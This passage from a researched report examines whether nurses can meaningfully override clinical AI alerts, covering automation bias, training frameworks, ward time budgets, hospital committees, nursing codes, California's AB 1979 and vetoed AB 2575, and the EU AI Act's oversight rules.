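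In AI Frontiers, the method's developers write that it needs "considerable planning and expertise" and is "expensive and slow" compared with automated tests of an algorithm alone. They are working on software and a step-by-step guide so that people with little statistical training can run simpler versions. They also argue that hospitals can't avoid the expense by choosing the right staff, because neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

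The developers report that every test so far has revealed significant weaknesses. This could mean that most AI tools have dangerous weaknesses, or that a method designed to find hard cases will always reveal some weaknesses. The developers warn against just patching each problem, because a patch can introduce new problems and no test covers everything. They would rather help professionals recognise failures and recover from them. But the Ohio State participants apparently couldn't recognise the failures, so a hospital that finds such a weakness may still not know how to fix it.

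### Courses and frameworks

Many nurses have had no training in AI, and several groups have proposed what they should learn. In *N.U.R.S.E.S. embracing artificial intelligence*, Hoelscher and Pugh (2025) propose a six-part framework covering the basics of AI, its practical uses, its dangers, training for staff, ethics, and nurses' influence on how the technology develops. Topics include what a language model is, how biased data lead to unequal care, and why nurses need a backup plan for when the software fails. Much of the framework addresses nurse leaders, who choose tools and pay for training. The paper is a guide and does not test whether nurses who learn this material make better decisions.

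*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) is closer to bedside work. It presents seven principles, with matching actions, based on a review of 14 publications. Under the framework, nurses should ask whether an alert fits their own assessment and whether anyone has validated the tool in patients like theirs. They should also override the AI when clinical signs contradict it. The principles' initials spell NURSE-AI, the framework's original name. The researchers dropped that name because another publication had used it, so the current name is less useful for remembering the principles.

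Alqaisi and colleagues asked 31 nursing and healthcare professionals, most of them in Jordan, to rate how relevant each principle was. On average, 78% rated a principle as relevant, below the researchers' 90% standard. Among the 18 with expertise in AI or nursing informatics, the average was about 74%. Understanding the AI's limitations and biases had the lowest overall rating, with 21 of the 31 considering it relevant, which is surprising because so much else depends on it.

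Even unanimous approval would have shown only that experts liked the principles, as Alqaisi and colleagues acknowledge. They call the framework a cognitive aid that still needs testing in use. The advice to override the AI when clinical signs contradict it also assumes that the nurse notices the contradiction, but after seeing a low score, she may find the same signs less alarming.

*Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* describes students who could operate AI tools but struggled to explain the basis for a recommendation or relate it to an individual patient. It also cites a staged course with hands-on exercises, case studies and reflective discussion that improved students' skills and their use of those skills in clinical work. This is better evidence than expert approval, but students can become more skilled with AI without getting better at catching its mistakes.

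The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In the German wound study, nurses and physicians with certified wound-care training agreed with fewer of the AI's errors than those without it. If that difference comes from the training, time spent on clinical knowledge may protect patients more than time spent learning how neural networks work.

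### Debriefs, named decisions and speaking up

The measures above are mainly for nurses who misjudge a patient because of the AI. They would do less for a nurse who suspects that a patient is in danger and uses a green icon as an excuse not to look. Three team routines might help with this kind of moral disengagement, but all three come from settings without AI.

One approach is to record who made an important decision and why. A nurse who has to write "I didn't check him because the icon was green" may go and check him instead, because that is harder to write than an ordinary clinical reason such as "I didn't call the doctor because his breathing had settled." Such a record would also make it harder to attribute the decision to the software or to spread it over the whole team.

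People in the die-roll experiments were more honest when they had to spell out their instructions, and people in the flight-simulator experiments were more careful when they had to justify what they did. These results also suggest that written reasons could help nurses judge for themselves, though neither study tested nurses' notes. A written reason takes perhaps a minute, and staff may soon replace it with a stock phrase, so a ward should ask for one only at important decisions. It should ask for a reason whether the nurse follows the AI or overrides it, because otherwise agreeing will again be less work.

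*NAIL-G*, another framework for nurses and AI, includes documenting the AI's involvement, reporting concerns and learning from near misses. It suggests measuring how many AI recommendations nurses verify and how many near misses they report each quarter. A rise in reports could mean that the AI is making more errors or that nurses are more willing to report them. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show whether any of this changes what nurses do.

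An ethics debrief is a short meeting in which a team discusses the moral side of a difficult case. Hospitals have used them mainly to help staff with moral distress. After an incident with AI, a team could ask whether anyone had doubted the AI's score and kept quiet, and what they had told themselves at the time. Learning what happened to the patient would also make the harm harder to play down. Half an hour is a lot of time for a ward, so debriefs would have to be occasional. They could also give the team a shared excuse if everyone leaves agreeing that "the system missed it".

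Routines for speaking up give staff agreed words for an objection. In one version, a nurse says first that she is concerned, then that she is uncomfortable, and finally that this is a safety issue. In another, borrowed from aviation, she repeats her concern at least once if she gets no proper answer. Both take only seconds and work better on a team where people feel safe to disagree.

Adam Hart didn't need help finding the words. A routine would have helped him only if it had also told the charge nurse what to do when he objected, such as holding the fluids while a physician examined the woman. (Whether a nurse has the authority to insist on that depends on the hospital's rules.)

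It is unclear how well such routines would work with AI. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that carries out tasks with some independence, found no study evaluating accountability or redress after an AI error.

### Is there time for this on an understaffed ward?

Many nurses would say they have no time for extra steps, with good reason. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, all 14 staff interviewed about a heart and lung intensive care unit brought up alarm fatigue. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false, but felt ethically obliged to check every one. Promises that AI will free up time are hard to rely on. The review of agentic AI found only two studies of nurses using such systems in real clinical work, and no proof that they reduced nurses' total workload.

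The time required depends heavily on the step. Suppose a nurse has six patients and takes three rounds of observations in a shift, which makes 18 assessments. A ten-second rating for each would take three minutes in total, a 30-second wait before each score would take nine, and a one-minute written reason for each would take 18. Requiring written reasons for every patient would be unreasonable on a short-staffed night.

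A ward could make time for the rating by cutting alerts. In the 20-bed unit with 120 scores a day, a rating that takes ten seconds per score would take 20 minutes a day. If each alert takes five minutes to check, going from six alerts a day to two saves the same 20 minutes. The ward would have to decide whether the rating was worth losing some useful warnings.

It could also reserve the slower steps for cases where the nurse and the software disagree. If they disagree on two of her 18 assessments and she spends two extra minutes on each, this adds four minutes to her shift. When they agree, she can reasonably move on if she recorded her own view first, because that makes the agreement more informative.

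Besides taking time, an extra click can break a nurse's concentration, and people find ways around steps that annoy them. A hospital should therefore time any new step on a real ward and check whether nurses still use it properly after a few months. Some wards may be so short of staff that even three minutes is too much. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people with too many other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they can't control. On such a ward, the hospital can't count a nurse's review as a safeguard, and it should either add staff or stop using AI systems that depend on nurses to catch their errors.

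## What do hospitals, professional bodies and laws do to protect nurses' judgement?

When reporters asked about disputed AI alerts, Kaiser and Adam Hart's hospital both said that clinicians still make the decisions. Whether they do depends on what happens when a nurse disagrees with the software during a shift, and a "dismiss" button alone does not ensure that the nurse can make the decision.

### Five conditions for a real power to override

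Suppose an alert at 3 a.m. recommends a treatment that a nurse thinks will harm her patient. The software and the hospital's protocol must both allow her to refuse. She needs time to examine him, and enough knowledge of the system's limits to judge whether it is likely to be wrong about a patient like him. If a colleague insists on the treatment, she needs to reach someone with more authority within minutes. She also needs protection from reprisal, because she will probably not override the alert if she expects to lose her job for it.

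One missing condition can make the others useless. If a hospital provided each of the five conditions on 80% of shifts, and each failed independently of the others, all five would be in place on only about a third of shifts (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions probably fail together, on short-staffed nights, so more than a third of shifts would have all five, but the worst shifts might have almost none.

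The evidence on how often nurses have these protections is patchy. The Advisory Board (2024) reports that in the 2024 National Nurses United survey, 29% of nurses at facilities with devices that capture images and sounds from patients said they couldn't change the AI's assessments, such as pain scores. These nurses can still treat the pain, but a wrong score stays in the record for the next shift. Many of the nurses in Incredible Health's survey had no training in AI and presumably know little about their systems' limits. Hospitals usually have a chain of command for clinical disagreements, but it may be too slow for an emergency. Hart got help only because a physician overheard him.

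Nobody appears to have counted how often hospitals punish nurses for overriding AI. A low count could mean either that hospitals tolerate overrides or that nurses are afraid to make them.

### What hospitals do

UC Davis Health called the BioButton chest sensor "transformational" when it introduced the device in 2023, Scientific American reports. Melissa Beebe's union contract gave her the right to request a formal discussion with managers before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. By Beebe's account, managers had few clear answers and saw the nurses as resistant to technology. Managers told nurses that the sensor could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe objected that it couldn't detect earlier signs such as slurred speech, and that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come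 late in such a stroke.

According to Beebe, the hospital dropped the sensor after nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital's only stated reason was that the sensor had no clear advantage over the existing monitors, which it kept running during the pilot.

The contract gave nurses the right to be heard but no veto, and neither account shows that their objections decided the outcome. The pilot was probably the better safeguard, because the existing monitors stayed in place, so nurses didn't have to depend on the sensor and the hospital could compare the two.

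*Not All Signs of Potential Harm Are Quantifiable*, a post on the nursing journal blog AJN Off the Charts, describes another hospital system that compared a risk tool with its nurses' concerns about patients. The nurses often identified real problems that the tool had missed, and the hospital system decided not to use the tool. Managers treated the nurses' disagreement as evidence about the tool, which gave the nurses' judgement more influence than a right to dismiss alerts would have.

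Nurses at several locations of the hospital chain HCA complain that its scheduling tool, Timpani, ignores their shift preferences, and they have raised concerns about staffing, Twenter reports. These are still mostly allegations. HCA has promoted AI scheduling as a way to save nurse managers hours of work on rosters, and it could do that even if the nurses are right. HCA could test the complaint about preferences by comparing the shifts nurses requested with those they got, before and after Timpani was introduced. The staffing complaint is harder to settle, because people disagree about how many nurses a ward needs.

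Scheduling also needs a different kind of override. A bedside nurse can refuse to give a medicine, but she can't add another nurse to the shift. Someone on duty has to be able to change the roster and pay for extra staff. In Wells and Park's composite account, Susan could find no such person.

Many hospitals have committees that review AI tools before staff use them, and nurses want seats on these committees. Brad Goettl told Hagland that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs a nurse who works in triage as well as one who specialises in informatics. The informatics nurse knows how an alert moves through the record, and the triage nurse knows what it is like to receive one while assessing a patient. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, admitted to Scientific American that he staffed his data-science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer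 objected.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* describes hospitals' efforts on training and oversight committees as inconsistent. Giving nurses seats on these committees may not achieve much by itself, because one nurse on a committee of 15 can lose every vote. A committee that meets monthly also can't help a nurse at 3 a.m., but it can decide most of what she will face then, including the alert threshold, the protocol that follows an alert, and whether she can change the score. Nurses' seats probably matter most on committees that control those settings and can withdraw a tool after it goes live.

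### What professional bodies demand

The American Nurses Association (2026) held a one-day meeting of nursing leaders on AI in April 2026 and published their conclusions in May. The leaders listed the erosion of professional judgement and unclear liability among the main risks, and called for nurse-led guardrails, a practical "playbook" and more training. Pennic (2026), in *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, reports two stronger principles, that nurses should have final authority in all care decisions and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can explain to the user, are incompatible with professional accountability.

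Taken literally, the demand that nurses have final authority would give them more power than they have without AI, since physicians order most treatment. It is easier to defend a narrower demand that no software should be able to overrule a nurse within her own work, and that nobody should use its output to silence her objection to an order.

Knowing how often an alert is wrong on her ward might help a nurse more than an account of how it works, though the objection to black boxes is understandable. Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad advice, and nurses already use many instruments whose workings they couldn't explain. They rely on those instruments because someone has tested them.

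The association can't compel hospitals to do any of this. It also calls for AI literacy as a core competence, but that duty would fall on nurses, and an employer or licensing board could use it against a nurse who made a mistake. If hospitals adopted only that recommendation, they would add to nurses' duties without giving them more power.

The International Council of Nurses, a federation of national associations, tells nurses in the 2021 revision of its code of ethics to make sure that AI and care robots support human relationships and don't replace them. The aim is sound, but a nurse has little influence over it if the hospital has already bought the robot.

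Nurses who break the code of the UK's nursing regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, can lose their registration. The code, last updated in 2018, has no rule specific to AI, but it requires nurses to raise concerns about patient safety and forbids them to obstruct or victimise a colleague who does so. A British charge nurse who punished someone for questioning an alert could therefore have to answer to the regulator, though the code would not apply to a manager who isn't a nurse.

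### California's two bills

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that requires health facilities to preserve clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another that would have protected clinicians who relied on their own judgement to go against an AI system. The California Nurses Association had sponsored both bills.

California's new law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Hospitals and clinics will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform work that requires a state licence. The law covers AI that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It probably doesn't cover scheduling software like Timpani, which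 is used to decide who works, not how to treat a patient.

The April version of California's AB 1979 was stricter than the final one. It would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving a decision based on it (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). In *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), Farouk objected on behalf of the state's hospitals that this would make an institution legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do. The final version instead protects the clinician's ability to exercise judgement, and the hospitals dropped their opposition (California Hospital Association, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, 2026).

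The hospitals had a point, because a hospital can't make a nurse think, though it can give her time, information and someone to call. The bill's final wording focuses on what a hospital controls, but much of its effect will depend on what regulators and courts consider "reasonable". The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced this part of the package under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", although nurses sponsored the bill and it also covers other licensed professionals.

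The vetoed bill, AB 2575, was more specific. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), which analysed the April version, hospitals would have had to tell staff that they could override an AI system when their judgement or the standard of care called for it. The bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding the AI or relying on it, and let workers who suffered retaliation complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It would also have limited one defence that developers and hospitals might use against liability. LegiScan's *Bill Text* also includes a right for staff to request a summary of how the system produces its output.

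According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. This is a real difficulty, because if a hospital dismissed a nurse after she overrode an alert, it would presumably argue that she had examined the patient badly, and the commissioner would have to judge whether that was the real reason for the dismissal. The commissioner could have taken expert advice, or lawmakers could have given the clinical question to the nursing board.

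Cost was another objection to the bill, but little of the estimated cost came from protecting overrides. The University of California expected to spend about $30 million a year, mainly on collecting and auditing information from software companies. The state expected enforcement of the retaliation ban to cost the Labor Commissioner a little over $300,000 a year, or about 1% of that. (Neither figure includes what hospitals might lose if the ban made it harder to discipline careless staff.)

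California law gives nurses some protection. An older state law forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who report unsafe care. Dismissing an alert may not count as a report, however, so a nurse may be safer if she also puts her concern in writing. Another bill that Newsom signed stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes a Kaiser call handler whose hoarse voice caused her trouble with software that scored her empathy. Her employer could no longer dismiss her because of a bad score alone. The law does not protect a nurse whose manager punishes her for an override, because a person made that decision.

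### Laws elsewhere

The European Union has the most detailed rules on what human oversight of AI should involve. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also explicitly requires that these people be able to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

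None of this applies yet to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias may also help less than the drafters hoped.

Since May 2025, a US federal anti-discrimination rule has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their "patient care decision support tools" use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule could lead a hospital to fix a biased score, but it gives nurses no right to override one. California's SB 503, which has been signed into law, has a similar aim. It will also require developers to tell hospitals how they tested a system and what its limitations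 are, but this will help nurses only if hospitals pass the information on.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, introduced in 2025 and still a proposal, would come closer to what nurses' unions want. Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* summarises it as protecting health workers who override AI or report safety concerns about it. Illinois General Assembly's *Registered Nurse Use of AI* (2026) describes a state bill, sent to a committee in February 2026, that would allow AI as decision support only under a registered nurse's control. It would also make violations of its AI rules grounds for disciplining nurses. A nurse could then be disciplined over software her hospital chose, unless the hospital gave her real control of it.

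The main measures meet the five conditions unevenly.

| Condition | California's AB 1979 (from January 2027) | California's AB 2575 (vetoed) | EU AI Act (not yet applied to medical devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with a notice to staff | Yes |
| Time | Only if "reasonable steps" include it | No | Perhaps, as part of "support" |
| Knowledge of limits | Only if "reasonable steps" include it | A summary on request | Yes |
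| Someone to escalate to | Only if "reasonable steps" include it | No | Perhaps, as part of "support" |
| Protection from reprisal | Only if "reasonable steps" include it | Yes | No |

Lawmakers can easily give nurses permission to override AI systems because it costs almost nothing. Nurses also need time to use their judgement, which is more expensive to provide, and none of these measures sets a minimum amount of it. California limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse, under a law that long predates these systems. This limit may protect nurses' judgement more than a notice about overrides would.

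### When an override harms the patient

Nurses can be wrong too. The California Hospital Association's *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* gives the case of a clinician who wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert, and the patient is then harmed. The association argued that under the bill a hospital could not have responded with peer review, discipline or any other remedy. If so, the bill would have protected a nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient, and the next patient might have been harmed as a result.

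According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill banned only retaliation based "solely" on an override or on reliance, and left intact the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could apparently still have disciplined the nurse for failing to examine her patient, but it would have had to show that this was its reason. A cautious hospital might have avoided even a reasonable review for fear of a complaint. The bill could have stated more clearly that hospitals may review any decision and may discipline staff for poor care, but not for disagreement alone.

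The way a hospital chooses cases for review can make nurses' judgement look worse than it is. Suppose nurses examine their patients and dismiss 50 alerts in a month, of which 45 were false and five were true. If the hospital reviews only the overrides that came before a patient got worse, it will see only the five true alerts, and every override it reviews will look like a mistake, although nurses were right nine times in ten. A random sample of ten overrides would include about nine correct ones. A matching sample of alerts that nurses followed would show how often following them did harm.

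Serious harm still needs its own investigation, whatever the random sample shows, with the same questions after an override as after compliance.

### Can oversight be more than a signature?

Critics of human oversight think much of this effort could backfire. In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide this oversight, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A hospital might similarly buy a poor alert system because a nurse will check each alert, then give her only 20 seconds to do it. She would approve nearly everything, and her name in the record would make the system look safer than it is.

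An experiment from 2023 supports the first half of this argument. As the California State Assembly describes it, clinicians used X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76% to 78% with a well-designed AI model and 62% with a systematically biased one. Explanations of the AI's output did not solve the problem.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it enables clinicians to independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't depend on whether a nurse with eight patients has time to do that review. The option to review can therefore help a product avoid regulatory scrutiny even if nurses seldom use it.

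This criticism of oversight doesn't justify removing the nurse. In one case, Hart's refusal apparently prevented harm, and without him nobody at the bedside would have objected. Defenders of oversight can also reply that the criticism applies to oversight that nobody has measured or funded, and that hospitals can measure and fund it.

Hospitals can easily check whether nurses have enough time to review alerts. A nurse in a remote monitoring centre who receives 200 alerts in a 12-hour shift has 3.6 minutes for each, if she takes no breaks. If a proper review takes five minutes, she can complete at most 144. The hospital then has to add staff, cut alerts or accept that she will clear the other 56, more than a quarter of the total, without a proper review.

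Whether nurses catch errors is harder to measure. A high approval rate is little evidence either way, because nurses should approve most of a good system's recommendations. A hospital could instead test its nurses by planting, say, 40 wrong recommendations among realistic simulated cases. If they caught 12, or 30%, their true catch rate would probably lie between 18% and 45%. The hospital would then know that its nurses miss most of the system's errors, at least in simulation, and that it can't rely on their review to make a weak system safe.

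Such tests could also help define California's "reasonable steps". A hospital's records of how many minutes its nurses have for each alert, and how many planted errors they catch, would be better evidence that they can exercise their judgement than a policy stating that they may always override the AI.
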